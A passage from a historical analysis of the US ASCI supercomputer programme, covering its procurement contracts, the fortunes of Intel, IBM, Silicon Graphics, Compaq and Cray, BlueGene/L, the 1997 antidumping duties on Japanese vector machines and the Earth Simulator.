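- Sun was to build a trial network and test whether it worked correctly as it grew.

The immediate purpose was to help build the 30-teraflop/s machine. Fifty million dollars was about 6% of what the department expected to spend on ASCI computers through 2004, or roughly $3 million a year for each company. That was cheap if it removed a bottleneck from machines costing around $100 million or more each. Because the money paid for a component, other buyers could benefit too. PathForward contracts improved a network made by Quadrics, Meiko's successor. Los Alamos used the network in Q, and Livermore then used it in a large Linux cluster bought with money from outside ASCI. Later contracts also paid for software, including the Lustre file system.

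A weakness of the method was that a "gap" depended on two forecasts. The first was of what ASCI would need, which came from the Curve and so from the 1994 estimate. A lower target or a later date would have removed some gaps. The second was of what companies would do without help, and the companies knew far more about that than the laboratories did. A manufacturer had little reason to volunteer that it already planned to develop something the government was offering to pay for. It is plausible that nobody would have built a network for 10,000 processors by 2001 without a subsidy, but the gap analysis could not prove it.

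### When the supplier fell short

While negotiating for Blue Pacific, Livermore and IBM agreed that if IBM ran into trouble, they would look for a solution acceptable to both. The agreement became a standard clause in Livermore's ASCI contracts with IBM. In the sample contract for Purple, the supplier promises only "reasonable efforts" to deliver on the agreed terms and schedule. If it cannot, both sides agree to renegotiate the work and, if necessary, the price. Mark Seager, Livermore's chief technical negotiator, told Larzelere that a second provision let either side leave the contract without heavy penalties if those talks failed. Staff called the two provisions the "partnership" and "unwind" language.

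Blue Pacific soon tested the idea. IBM could not finish its new node on time, and headquarters did not want to tell Congress about a delay so early in the programme, so the two sides settled on an older, slower node. But IBM's largest switch could not connect enough of the older nodes to reach 3 teraflop/s, so IBM built three separate machines of about 1.3 teraflop/s each and linked them through gateways. The links were fast enough for Linpack, on which Blue Pacific ranked second in the world, but too slow for a weapons calculation to run across all three machines. The laboratory got more peak speed than it had asked for but a less capable machine. McCoy and colleagues say this did little harm at the time, because the programs were not yet ready to use the whole machine.

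IBM's lawyers were more cautious about BlueGene/L, which was still an experimental design, and refused to commit the company to strict performance figures. Nowak suggested that the two sides begin with targets and turn them into firm requirements once they knew more. Livermore would pay IBM to design and build a small test system, after which either side could withdraw without owing the other anything. The agreement is the clearest evidence that flexible terms were necessary, because IBM would not have signed a conventional contract.

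The table compares what the laboratories expected with what they got.

| Machine | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Pacific | One 3-teraflop/s machine with a new node | Three linked machines with an older node, 3.9 teraflop/s in total |
| Blue Mountain | Up to 4,096 processors sharing one memory | 48 units, each with 128 processors sharing a memory |
| White | About 10 teraflop/s | 12.3 teraflop/s, after IBM replaced faulty parts |
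| Q | 30 teraflop/s | 20 teraflop/s |
| Purple | 100 teraflop/s by December 2004 | 92.8 teraflop/s, about six months late |
| BlueGene/L | 360 teraflop/s | 367 teraflop/s |

Four of the six fell short in some important way. The loss at Blue Mountain was probably more serious than the speeds suggest. Silicon Graphics' proposal had been attractive because programmers would not need to pass messages between processors, but the machine had 48 separate memories, so they did need to. A strict contract would have required the company to make up the difference or pay for it, but ASCI's terms passed much of the risk that a design would not work to the laboratories, and so to the public.

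ASCI's contracts were flexible about what a supplier had to design, but the supplier still carried some of the risk because it had to deliver a machine that worked. White's nodes failed at random after IBM installed the machine, and Livermore refused to accept it. The computer, worth about $100 million, stayed on IBM's books while engineers spent weeks tracing the fault to small connectors inside the nodes. IBM then replaced every connector, at considerable expense.

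A laboratory could also renegotiate after signing a contract. In November 2002 Livermore and IBM signed a $290 million contract for Purple and BlueGene/L. Headquarters had set that budget, originally for Purple alone, by applying Moore's law to the price of one earlier machine, Q. About $230 million of it was for Purple. IBM had proposed nodes designed for business customers, which were more reliable than the laboratories needed. Seager calculated that Livermore could build a Linux cluster of about 90 teraflop/s for around $80 million, and when ASCI's budget came under pressure, the laboratory used his figures to renegotiate. IBM switched to smaller, cheaper nodes, and the price of Purple fell below $150 million. The change delayed Purple by six months and left it 7 teraflop/s short of its target.

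Renegotiation worked in the public's favour because Livermore had people who could design a credible alternative. It had also just built a Linux cluster, Thunder, that ranked second in the world and cost less than $20 million. A buyer without that knowledge would have had much less to bargain with, even with the same clause. IBM's executives complained to Livermore's director about the money they had lost. McCoy and colleagues accept that the complaint had some merit, but suspect that IBM had set its original price for Purple high enough to help pay for BlueGene/L.

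## What happened to the companies that built the machines?

Five companies built the eight large machines that ASCI bought in its first ten years. Intel stopped building supercomputers soon after it delivered Red. IBM built four of the eight and became the leading maker of very large computers. Silicon Graphics went bankrupt, and Compaq dropped the processor it had used in Q. Cray Inc. turned Red Storm into a product line and relied on its sales for years. Cray Inc. was the only one whose ASCI contract was large compared with its total sales, so the fortunes of the other four depended mostly on the rest of their business.

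### Intel

On 5 January 1995 ASCI's planners met at Bishop's Lodge, outside Santa Fe, and Weigand asked each laboratory what the first machine should be. Larzelere writes that Weigand expected Los Alamos and Livermore to ask for vector computers with a modest amount of parallel processing. Barsis wanted the massively parallel machine that became Red. Weigand chose Barsis's proposal and announced that the machine would go to Sandia, ten months before Congress funded ASCI. The computing directors of the other two laboratories had each expected to get the first purchase. That evening Weigand phoned Reis to warn him that the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore would probably call. Reis asked whether the decision was right, Weigand said yes, and it stood.

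Sandia was an odd choice based on need, since it could still test most of the non-nuclear parts it was responsible for. But it had the best record with parallel machines. Three of its researchers won the first Gordon Bell Prize, for parallel computing, on an nCUBE machine in 1987, according to Sandia LabNews' *Sandia's heritage in Advanced Simulation and Computing*. Grant Heffelfinger, a retired Sandia director, told the newspaper that this expertise had been a bargaining chip for getting Sandia into ASCI at all. Weigand had worked on parallel computers at Sandia, so he knew the technology well but was not a neutral judge.

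The department announced the contract, worth about $50 million, on 7 September 1995. Intel gave the job to Justin Rattner's team, which had built the company's Paragon. On 4 December 1996, at Intel's plant in Beaverton, Oregon, Red passed one teraflop/s on Linpack, less than four weeks before Barsis's deadline. Intel then took it apart and shipped it to Sandia, which had it running by the following June.

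Many computer scientists had thought a teraflop/s impossible before 2000. Norris Parker Smith of the trade newsletter HPCwire imagined Red abandoned in a dusty museum. A university computer scientist wrote to him that the first teraflop/s machine would arrive by 1999 and consist entirely of small shared-memory computers. The prediction was wrong about the date, but it fairly described the machines ASCI bought next, since Blue Mountain, Blue Pacific, White and Q all used shared-memory nodes.

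Red lasted about ten years, which LabNews describes as twice the usual life of a supercomputer. Intel had given it a faster network than its first processors needed, so in 1999 Sandia could install newer processors and raise the Linpack speed to 2.4 teraflop/s without replacing the rest of the machine.

Intel had left the business by then. Larzelere says it left because it realised it was competing with the computer makers that bought its processors. This is plausible, because a server maker would not want its processor supplier bidding against it. Intel also had little financial reason to stay, as its sales in 1996 were nearly $21 billion. It continued to earn money from supercomputing by selling processors, and by 2005 Livermore and Sandia both had Linux clusters, built by other companies, with thousands of Intel processors.

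Even so, the engineers were proud of ASCI Red. When Sandia retired the machine, Rattner recalled driving past the building in Beaverton and thinking that the world's fastest computer was inside, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's ASCI Red, world's first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned*.

### IBM

In November 1994 IBM's fastest computer ranked 54th in the world, at 12.1 gigaflop/s on Linpack. The company had been in crisis, partly because other manufacturers were selling cheaper copies of its personal computers and customers were moving away from its large mainframes. It had begun joining its RS/6000 workstations into parallel machines, first the SP1 in 1993 and then the SP2.

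In 1995, Reis and Weigand visited as many computer company chief executives as they could to ask for machines that were not in anyone's business plan. Lou Gerstner, who had taken over IBM two years earlier, told Reis that the company would help. Afterwards he asked Nick Donofrio, one of his executives, whether IBM could do it, and Donofrio thought it could.

Bruce Tarter, Livermore's director, told Larzelere that most of his staff preferred the Silicon Graphics proposal for Blue because its shared memory would make programs easier to write. David Cooper, the new head of computing, argued that Livermore trailed Finland in computing power and could not risk a failure. IBM's proposal was more conservative, and the company had decades of engineering experience. The laboratory directors agreed that Livermore would take the IBM machine and Los Alamos the Silicon Graphics one. Livermore's partnership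 with IBM lasted through four machines.

Blue Pacific was a compromise, with three linked machines in place of one. It also had trouble storing results. GAO reported in 1999 that a program running on 1,000 processors had to write 1,000 separate files. But the machine was fast enough to change IBM's standing. In *Tera Rex*, a trade article from that year, Menke listed a dozen companies from supercomputing's first boom and found only Cray Research still marketing new supercomputers aggressively. Menke credited IBM, a latecomer, with a "remarkable leap" from mainframes.

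White followed in 2000. It had 512 nodes of 16 processors each, connected by a switch that IBM had developed partly with PathForward money, and it took first place on the Top500 that November. Its processors came from IBM's workstation and server business, in line with the Blue request, so ASCI was paying for an unusually large version of something IBM sold to other customers.

Purple was the last large ASCI machine of this type. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which also bought large computers, helped Livermore persuade IBM to make the cheaper eight-processor node that Purple used. Purple's main advantage was that weapons programs written for Blue Pacific and White were easy to move to it. In November 2005 IBM had built the three fastest computers in the world. Purple was third, behind BlueGene/L and a smaller Blue Gene at IBM's own research centre.

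### BlueGene/L

BlueGene/L came from outside IBM's server business. In 1998 Paul Messina of the California Institute of Technology succeeded Weigand as head of ASCI. He thought the programme had been buying whatever manufacturers could deliver soon, and wanted it to support designs the market was not already producing. Funding for such designs began in fiscal 2001.

Nowak and Seager found a candidate in 2000 while visiting IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center to look at networks. A researcher there described a computer that IBM was designing for physicists at Columbia University. It would do only calculations in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks into protons and neutrons. Physicists simulate this force on a grid of points, and each point exchanges data directly only with its neighbours. A machine for this work can have a very large number of modest processors,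 as long as each has fast links to those next to it. Seager told Larzelere that the network was interesting but that ASCI would want the whole computer. IBM had its own reasons to develop the idea, since in December 1999 it had announced a $100 million project, called Blue Gene, to build a computer for studying how proteins fold.

The main appeal of slower chips was a lower electricity bill. Red used 1.6 megawatts, and Q would need 2.5 megawatts and nearly nine times as much floor space. The power a chip uses in switching is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, and a slower chip can run at a lower voltage. If halving the clock speed lets the designer cut the voltage by 20%, power falls to 0.5 × 0.8², or 32% of what it was. Two slower chips can then do the same arithmetic as one fast chip for 64% of the electricity, as long as the program can keep both busy.

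IBM put two such processors on a single chip, along with network circuits and some fast memory. Each chip and its separate memory chips made one node, with a peak of 5.6 gigaflop/s. The full machine had 65,536 nodes in 64 cabinets, for a peak of 367 teraflop/s. Each processor was only about a third as fast as one of Purple's, but there were almost 11 times as many. One network linked each node to its neighbours in three dimensions, another gathered and distributed data across the whole machine, and a third synchronized the processors.

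IBM aimed to keep BlueGene/L's power use below one megawatt. That would have given at least 360 teraflop/s per megawatt, compared with about 8 for Q and 4 for the Earth Simulator, a vector supercomputer that NEC built in Japan. Even at twice the planned power, BlueGene/L would have been more than 20 times as efficient as Q.

BlueGene/L used little power but had only 33 terabytes of memory, or about 0.09 bytes for each flop/s. The Purple request had required at least 0.5. A weapons code that needed a lot of memory per processor would not fit. Other laboratories and headquarters also doubted that programmers could use so many processors, so ASCI convened outside experts in Berkeley in early 2001. They strongly supported the research but advised ASCI to put working programs ahead of an early full-size machine. When Livermore and IBM signed the research contract that November, Nowak said the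 design would suit only an important subset of the calculations, those that divide easily among tens of thousands of processors.

IBM then offered a full-size version as an option in its bid for Purple, and both machines went into the contract of November 2002. In 2004 a quarter of the full-size machine reached 70.7 teraflop/s on Linpack, about twice the speed of the Earth Simulator, and ranked first on the Top500. The following year Livermore scientists used the whole machine to simulate more than 500 million atoms of molten tantalum as the metal solidified. The program ran at more than 100 teraflop/s for seven hours, over a quarter of the peak speed. The machine was designed for problems like this, in which atoms interact mostly with their neighbours.

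IBM sold smaller Blue Gene/L systems to other research centres, then released Blue Gene/P in 2007 and Blue Gene/Q about five years later. The largest Blue Gene/Q went to Livermore and had a peak of 20 petaflop/s, more than 50 times that of BlueGene/L. Most buyers were publicly funded centres, such as Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago and the Jülich research centre in Germany. IBM ended the line after Blue Gene/Q. Blue Gene was a commercial product, but it never had the wide business market that ASCI's planners had wanted for the Blue machines.

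### Did ASCI help IBM recover?

David Turek, an IBM vice president who had led the company's early ASCI work, wrote in 2015 that the programme was "instrumental in IBM's rebound after the company's near-collapse" (reprinted in Russell, 2015, *'ASCI' Turns 20; David Turek Offers IBM Retrospective*).

IBM's recovery in the 1990s does not appear to have depended on ASCI. The company lost about $8 billion in 1993 but made about $3 billion in 1994, and it had been profitable for two years when it signed the Blue contract in 1996. GAO put the combined cost of the two Blue machines at almost $220 million. White cost about $100 million, and the contract for Purple and BlueGene/L was worth $290 million. The total is about $610 million over nine years, which overstates IBM's share because it includes Silicon Graphics' part of the Blue money. Even so, it is less than 1% of IBM's 1996 sales of about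 $76 billion.

Turek's claim is much stronger if it is about the supercomputer business. He recalled that an earlier attempt to turn mainframes into supercomputers had failed, and that for ASCI he recruited young engineers willing to rethink the design. IBM had to learn to connect thousands of processors, and to manufacture and test systems of that size. Few other customers would have paid it to learn this. But Turek also wrote that IBM had relaunched its supercomputing effort with a new strategy just before ASCI began, so it would probably have sold parallel machines without ASCI, though it would have had less reason to build the very largest ones.

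### Silicon Graphics

Silicon Graphics, known for its powerful graphics workstations, bought Cray Research in February 1996, the month the laboratories issued the Blue request. The laboratories extended the deadline so that the combined company could submit a joint proposal.

The company already sold the Origin 2000, in which up to 32 processors shared one memory, and it proposed to extend the design to 4,096 processors. Each processor would have had some memory close to it, but a program could have read any part of the machine's memory without sending a message.

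Each processor keeps copies of the data it uses often in its own small, fast memory, called a cache. When one processor changes a number, every other processor with a copy has to discard or update that copy, or the program will calculate with old data. The hardware has to keep track of all the copies. This is manageable with 32 processors, but with thousands, the record-keeping and network traffic become much harder to handle quickly.

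Silicon Graphics planned for 4,096 processors to share one memory in Blue Mountain, but it managed only 128. The machine still reached the promised peak of about 3 teraflop/s because it combined 48 of these 128-processor units, for a total of 6,144 processors, half again as many as proposed. Programmers had to pass messages between the units, which shared memory was meant to avoid.

Reliability was poor at first. GAO found in 1999 that Blue Mountain had not passed all its acceptance tests on time and had failed many times when running as a single machine. An outside committee had noted in April 1998 that users at Los Alamos rarely had access to the full system. On Linpack, Blue Mountain reached 1.6 teraflop/s, about half its peak, and Blue Pacific reached 2.1. Larzelere's appendix gives the same figures, although one of his chapters says both machines exceeded 3 teraflop/s on Linpack, which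 is roughly their peak.

Silicon Graphics kept building computers with large shared memories. In 2004 it built Columbia for NASA out of 20 computers with 512 processors each, and that November Columbia ranked second among the world's fastest supercomputers. But the company's main business, workstations, was shrinking. PCs with cheap graphics cards could do more and more of the same work, and customers stopped paying the higher price for workstations. ASCI's own researchers contributed to the shift by developing ways to display simulation results with cards designed for video games.

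Silicon Graphics filed for bankruptcy in 2006 and again in 2009, when Rackable Systems bought most of what remained and took the Silicon Graphics name. ASCI's contracts were too small to have prevented this. Even the entire $220 million for both Blue machines would have been only 6% of Silicon Graphics' fiscal 1997 sales of about $3.7 billion.

### Compaq and the Alpha chip

Compaq, mainly a PC maker, entered the supercomputer business in June 1998 by buying Digital Equipment, which made a fast processor called Alpha. Digital had won one of the first PathForward contracts four months earlier, so ASCI was paying to develop large Alpha machines before Compaq bid to build one.

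In 2000 Compaq beat Sun and IBM to the contract for Q, according to The Register's *Big Q in Big Deal over Big Bang* (2000). The award suggested that Compaq could become a serious supplier of supercomputers. France's atomic energy commission had already chosen a 5 teraflop/s Alpha computer, according to ITWeb's *French Atomic Energy Commission, CEA, picks Compaq's Alpha Technology* (2000). The National Science Foundation was paying $36 million for Compaq hardware and software for a supercomputer centre in Pittsburgh, according to Computerworld New Zealand.

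The most reliable figure for Q's price is probably the $215 million total in Los Alamos's *HighPerf Computing*, because the laboratory ran the purchase. The Register gave $150 million, and the department's announcement, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *DOE Supercomputing & Test Simulation Programme*, gave nearly $200 million.

Q was smaller than planned. The design had 12,000 processors, in 375 nodes of 32, and a peak of 30 teraflop/s, according to GCN's *Compaq to build 30-TFLOPS supercomputer for Energy* (2000). By April 2003 the plan was for 8,192 processors, in 2,048 nodes of four, and a total of 20.48 teraflop/s, according to *The ASCI Q System at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2003), a conference talk by John Morrison, who ran computing at Los Alamos. Both plans work out at 2.5 gigaflop/s per processor, so the chips were as fast as promised, but Los Alamos got about a third fewer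 of them.

The nodes were also an eighth of the planned size, the same as those in the Pittsburgh machine. The laboratory did get more memory than the department had announced, 22 terabytes instead of 12.

Los Alamos first ran Q as two separate halves. They ranked second and third on the Top500 of November 2002, each with 4,096 processors and a Linpack speed of 7.7 teraflop/s. The combined halves later reached 13.9 teraflop/s. Interference from the operating system initially slowed weapons programs on Q.

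Compaq abandoned Alpha in June 2001, ten months after the Q announcement, when it said it would move its large servers to Itanium, an Intel processor, and transfer Alpha technology and engineers to Intel. Hewlett-Packard, which had developed Itanium with Intel, bought Compaq in May 2002, before Los Alamos had finished installing Q. It kept selling Alpha machines for a few years, including one of the same type as Q to NASA for climate research, as InternetNews reported in *Gov. Supercomputers Get That Silicon Valley Sparkle*.

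Brooks's argument about killer micros explains what happened to Alpha, although Alpha was itself a microprocessor. Compaq sold far fewer Alphas than Intel sold PC processors, and Q would have used at most 12,000 Alphas. Even several supercomputer contracts could not pay for a processor design that ordinary customers were not buying in large numbers.

### Cray Inc.

Intel's departure left Sandia with no one to build a successor to Red. Sandia's staff experimented with a home-made cluster of Alpha workstations, then designed a new machine themselves. Bill Camp, who led Sandia's computing research, had the original idea. Cray Inc. built the machine. It was a small company that had begun as Tera Computer and took the Cray name when it bought the vector business from Silicon Graphics in 2000.

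Sandia and Cray announced the partnership in June 2002 and the contract, worth about $90 million, that October. Larzelere's text dates the contract to July 2004, but his chronology agrees with the earlier date. Like Red, Red Storm combined commodity processors, AMD Opterons, with a custom network, built around Cray's SeaStar chip. The processors used the same instructions as Red's, and the operating system and message passing were similar, so Sandia could move its programs across with little change. Red Storm reached 36.2 teraflop/s on Linpack, 83% of its peak. In November 2005 it ranked sixth in the world, just ahead of the Earth Simulator.

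The Red Storm contract was worth more than half of Cray's 2002 sales of about $155 million, which made it risky for the company. In 2004, while still finishing the machine, Cray lost about $200 million on sales of about $150 million, although much of the loss came from accounting charges and weak sales of other products.

Cray recovered by selling commercial versions of Red Storm, starting with the XT3 in 2004 and followed by the XT4 and XT5. An XT5 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee became the fastest computer in the world in November 2009. According to LabNews, Red Storm had 124 descendants by the time Sandia retired it in 2012. That count comes from the laboratory that designed the machine, but the XT line certainly became Cray's main business. Cray's sales passed $700 million in 2015, and in 2019 Hewlett Packard Enterprise, one of the two companies formed when Hewlett-Packard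 split, bought it for about $1.3 billion.

### Which companies gained?

The table compares the total value of each company's ASCI machine contracts with its sales in one year near the first contract. The figures for IBM and Silicon Graphics are upper limits because both include the full price of the two Blue machines.

| Company | ASCI machines | Contracts compared with one year's sales | What happened next |
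|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Red | About $50 million, or 0.2% | Stopped building supercomputers but sold processors to companies that did |
| IBM | Blue Pacific, White, Purple, BlueGene/L | At most $610 million, or 0.8% | Built the world's fastest computer from late 2004 to 2009 |
| Silicon Graphics | Blue Mountain | At most $220 million, or 6% | Went bankrupt in 2006 and 2009 |
| Compaq | Q | $215 million, or 0.5% | Abandoned Alpha in 2001; Hewlett-Packard bought it in 2002 |
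| Cray Inc. | Red Storm | About $90 million, or 58% | Sold the XT line; independent until 2019 |

Larzelere calls keeping the industry in business "a central, if unstated, feature of ASCI's mission" and concludes that ASCI helped revive it. That is true of Cray Inc., which got a large order and a design it could sell to others, and partly true of IBM, which did not need ASCI to survive but might not have kept building the very largest machines without it. Silicon Graphics and the Alpha chip failed because too few customers outside the laboratories wanted what they offered, and ASCI bought far too little to make up the difference. Intel was in no financial difficulty and left the business by choice.

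ASCI's planners were wrong about which design would sell. Morrison told Larzelere that Los Alamos and Livermore thought massively parallel machines like Red were effective, but "we did not think that the marketplace was going to support them", so they backed shared-memory nodes instead. IBM did sell its shared-memory servers widely, but the other two companies that built ASCI machines this way, Silicon Graphics and Compaq, both failed to sustain their lines. Cray built its business on the successor to Red, and IBM sold three generations of Blue Gene, which also used small nodes and a custom network. Both companies sold these machines largely to government laboratories and publicly funded research centres, which reduced their dependence on the weapons programme but not on public money.

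## Did ASCI drive vector supercomputers out of the market?

In 1993 Cray Research, the leading maker of vector supercomputers, had about a third of the world market. By June 2004 its successor, Cray Inc., had 2% and IBM had more than half, according to the National Research Council's comparison of combined Linpack speed. One explanation is that ASCI, which had the largest American budget for big computers, spent it on machines with commodity processors, so vector companies lost a customer that had bought early copies of their machines since the 1970s. On this account, scientists whose programs need very fast memory were left with computers that suited those programs badly.

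The vector market was already in trouble when ASCI placed its first order. ASCI did stop buying vector machines, and some scientists ended up worse off. But in 1997 the US government also shut out the Japanese vector machines that many American scientists wanted.

### Cray and its owners

ASCI bought no vector computers in its first ten years, though it could have. Lost orders hurt a vector company badly because designing a new model costs the same however few the company sells. Cray put that cost at $75 million a year or more, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Vector Supercomputers from Japan* (1997). The commission also said that a company earning too little from one generation of machines would struggle to pay for the next.

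The timing does not fit the charge against ASCI, though. Cray's sales fell from about $920 million in 1994 to about $680 million in 1995, when ASCI ordered only Red. That drop was nearly three times the $86 million a year that the department later planned to spend on ASCI computers. The commission attributed the decline to shrinking demand from federally funded science and engineering, which made up between a third and a half of the vector market. Manufacturers turned to car, aerospace and energy companies, which increasingly wanted medium-sized machines. These had lower profit margins, and commodity processors were good enough to compete with them. Convex, the only other American company still making vector machines, stopped in June 1995.

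Silicon Graphics bought Cray Research for roughly three-quarters of a billion dollars in 1996, a poor time to buy because customers generally considered Cray's new top model, the T90, overpriced. In 2000 it sold the vector business for a small fraction of that sum to Tera Computer, a small Seattle company that had sold very few machines. Tera renamed itself Cray Inc. and brought out a new vector machine, the X1, in 2002. The National Research Council judged the X1 comparable in power to Japanese machines, but noted that Cray had needed substantial government money to develop it.

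ASCI probably could have kept a vector line going by 2002, when its entire machine budget of $86 million a year would have been more than half of Cray Inc.'s sales. In 1994, the same budget would have added only about a tenth to Cray Research's sales. ASCI did order a machine from Cray Inc. in 2002, but that machine, Red Storm, used commodity processors. ASCI helped Cray Inc. survive, but the company released only one more vector machine, the X2, in 2007 and then stopped making them.

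### The trade case against NEC

In May 1996 the federally funded organisation that runs the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), in Colorado, decided to lease four SX-4 vector supercomputers from the Japanese company NEC for five years, at a total of $35 million. No American public body had leased a Japanese supercomputer before. Fujitsu and Cray Research had also bid for the contract. In July Cray filed a complaint accusing Japanese makers of dumping, or selling abroad for less than fair value.

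In an antidumping case, the Commerce Department calculates the percentage by which the import price falls below fair value, and that percentage becomes the duty. The International Trade Commission decides whether the imports injure an American industry or threaten to.

The department set a duty of 454% for NEC, the highest in the history of American anti-dumping law, according to Messerlin's *Antidumping in Supercomputers or Supercomputing in Antidumping*. An importer would have had to deposit $45.4 million to bring in a $10 million machine. Fujitsu's rate was 173.08%, and other Japanese makers got the average of the two, 313.54%.

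These figures are weak evidence of what NEC and Fujitsu charged relative to their costs. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Notice of Final Determination of Sales at Less Than Fair Value* (1997), NEC did not answer the department's questionnaire, so officials used the number in Cray's complaint. Fujitsu answered some of the questions and then withdrew. For Fujitsu, officials adjusted Cray's calculation about NEC, using press reports that Fujitsu had sold a four-processor machine to an American oil-exploration company for $2 million. Cray wanted a rate of 388.74% for Fujitsu, but the department rejected it as speculative.

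The U.S. International Trade Commission then found that the imports threatened the American industry, which by this time meant Cray alone. The National Research Council's account wrongly says that the commission found actual injury and that the duties applied to all Japanese supercomputers; they covered only vector machines. A court later sent the case back, and the commission reached the same finding again by three votes to one. Richard Belluzzo, who ran Silicon Graphics, said after the ruling that NEC and Fujitsu had had "absolutely no impact" on its American supercomputer business, according to *Anti-Dumping Law Doesn't Compute*, published by the Cato Institute, which campaigns for free trade. His statement does not quite contradict the commission's finding, which concerned future harm.

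The case also produced some of the best evidence on how easily a commodity machine could replace a vector one, though both sides had a commercial interest in the answer. NEC and Fujitsu argued that the two kinds were interchangeable, which would have made Cray a small part of a large and healthy industry. They submitted a study showing that 82% of the commercial programs that ran on Cray's vector machines also ran on other kinds. Cray argued that vector machines were a separate product, and the U.S. International Trade Commission agreed. It found that almost any program could run on either kind, but that the study did not show how well the programs ran. Many customers who had moved their own programs reported that it took several person-years, and some had only limited success.

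One of NCAR's own staff had written that moving its programs from vector machines to shared-memory machines with ordinary processors would be "a trivial exercise". NCAR wanted the NEC machines, so it had a reason to agree with NEC. The National Research Council reported that after years of work, NCAR's programs ran on average at 4.5% of peak speed on one large IBM system and 5.7% on another. Rewriting the main climate models also caused delays during which scientists could do very little research.

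NCAR had cancelled the NEC deal a few weeks before the final ruling because the National Science Foundation decided not to contribute, according to USINFO (2001), a US government news service. The duties then deterred other buyers. Before 1998 each Top500 list had included between two and five Japanese machines that were new to the United States, and after 2000 there were none. Many Americans who would have preferred a Japanese vector machine bought commodity clusters instead. The ruling was meant to protect the last American vector company, but it pushed some vector users towards that company's competitors. The council concluded that import restrictions had not benefited the American industry.

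In February 2001, Cray itself asked for the duties to end (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2001). It had agreed to become the exclusive distributor of NEC's vector machines in North America. The Commerce Department lifted the duties that May, but Cray had not sold any of NEC's newer SX-6 machines in the United States by the time the council published its study.

The duties on Japanese vector machines probably did little harm to the weapons laboratories, since "Buy American" rules already covered many classified purchases. Climate scientists lost much more, because they had little say over ASCI's purchases and the duties kept them from buying the Japanese machines that were the obvious alternative.

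### The Earth Simulator

In 2002 NEC showed that a vector supercomputer could outperform the ASCI machines on the Linpack benchmark. It built the Earth Simulator for the Japanese government, which wanted to study climate, the oceans and the interior of the Earth. The machine had 5,120 custom vector processors in 640 shared-memory nodes, and a peak speed of 41 teraflop/s. It reached 35.9 teraflop/s on Linpack, about five times the 7.2 of ASCI White, which had been the fastest computer in the world. The Earth Simulator stayed at the top of the TOP500 list until the second half of 2004.

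Later in 2002, a Japanese team simulated the global atmosphere on the Earth Simulator at 26.6 teraflop/s, or 65% of peak. Their program differed from NCAR's and suited the machine well, so the gap between 65% and 5% is not an exact measure of the advantage of vector hardware, but climate researchers would still have considered that advantage substantial.

The Earth Simulator cost about $500 million, including its building, which is nearly two-thirds of what the Energy Department planned to spend on ASCI computers over nine years. But it cost no more per unit of Linpack speed than ASCI's machines of the period.

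| Machine | Year | Approximate cost ($ million) | Linpack speed (teraflop/s) | Cost per teraflop/s ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI White | 2000 | 100 | 7.2 | 14 |
| ASCI Q | 2002 | 215 | 13.9 | 15 |
| Earth Simulator | 2002 | 500, with building | 35.9 | 14 |
| Thunder (Linux cluster) | 2004 | under 20 | 19.9 | under 1 |

Linpack overstates how well commodity machines run programs that need fast memory, so the Earth Simulator was probably the best value of the first three for such programs. It compares less well with Thunder, which arrived two years later. Chips were cheaper by then, but that accounts for only a small part of the fourteenfold difference. Clusters like Thunder undercut both vector machines and ASCI's large custom-networked machines.

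Electricity was the Earth Simulator's weak point. At about 4 teraflop/s per megawatt, it would have needed around 10 megawatts.

Americans reacted strongly to the Earth Simulator. Jack Dongarra, who helps to compile the Top500, called it a "Computenik", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the country in 1957. In the calmer account of *Reinventing High Performance Computing* (Reed, Gannon and Dongarra, 2022), the United States had spent more than Japan but had spread the money over several machines and years. Much of the Japanese money also went into developing NEC's processor technology, whereas ASCI made only modest investments in industrial research. On this view, the Earth Simulator reflected the two governments' spending choices more than their companies' abilities.

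DARPA's High Productivity Computing Systems programme also started in 2002. Planning had begun before Japan's Earth Simulator ran, although people often describe the programme as an answer to it. Its managers thought the goal should be to cut the total time needed to get a result, including the time people spent writing and correcting programs, rather than to raise peak speed. They aimed for a tenfold improvement by about 2010. Five companies began the programme and DARPA narrowed the field twice. In 2006 it chose Cray and IBM for the final stage and promised each about $250 million.

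Neither IBM nor Cray produced a successor to the vector supercomputer. IBM built a powerful machine with its own processors, but in 2011 it withdrew from the contract to install the largest one, at the University of Illinois, because of the cost. Cray's machine, the XC30, went on sale in 2012 and sold well. Like ASCI Red, it combined a custom network with Intel's commodity processors.

### What the National Research Council recommended

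A Senate committee wanted to know what the Earth Simulator implied for ASCI, and told the Energy Department to ask the National Research Council. The department's Office of Science and ASCI itself sponsored the council's study, which came out in 2005, but the study still criticized the kind of computer ASCI preferred.

The committee was not alarmed by Japan's lead, because American companies had made 17 of the 20 fastest machines in 2003 and it thought the United States could have built an equal to the Earth Simulator for similar money. It worried that nobody would build another machine like it. Two of the three Japanese companies that made vector processors had already stopped, and the Japanese government seemed less willing to subsidise the third, NEC.

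The National Research Council concluded that commodity clusters met the needs of many users, including some with very demanding problems, but that other important programs needed faster memory, which only custom processors offered, or a faster network. It expected the second group to grow because processor speeds were rising much faster than memory speeds. Few customers outside government would pay for custom machines, so the government would have to keep their suppliers in business, and the Council recommended supporting at least two.

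The committee estimated that developing a new custom machine would cost nearly $200 million over about three years, or $70 million a year for one company and $140 million for two. By comparison, PathForward's first contracts paid four companies a total of about $12 million a year. Supporting one vector company would have taken most of ASCI's annual budget for computers, but less than a tenth of its total budget in 2001. ASCI could have afforded it by cutting some of its software work or other research.

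The council blamed much of the trouble on unstable funding and changing policies. Government priorities had shifted faster than the technology required, and small suppliers lost staff and investors while they waited for orders. The council suggested that agencies either guarantee steady purchases or pay for research directly, and cited a British proposal to buy three successive generations of one computer family over four to six years. It also wanted the agencies to plan together, because each bought supercomputers for its own work and none was responsible for ensuring that suppliers existed.

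ASCI had already tried something similar with IBM, which built four machines for Livermore over nine years. The vector companies had no similar arrangement. The committee was less impartial when it asked for more money for computing research, since many of its members worked in the field. But its argument about suppliers did not depend on that, and Cray's history supported it.

### Did vector computing come back?

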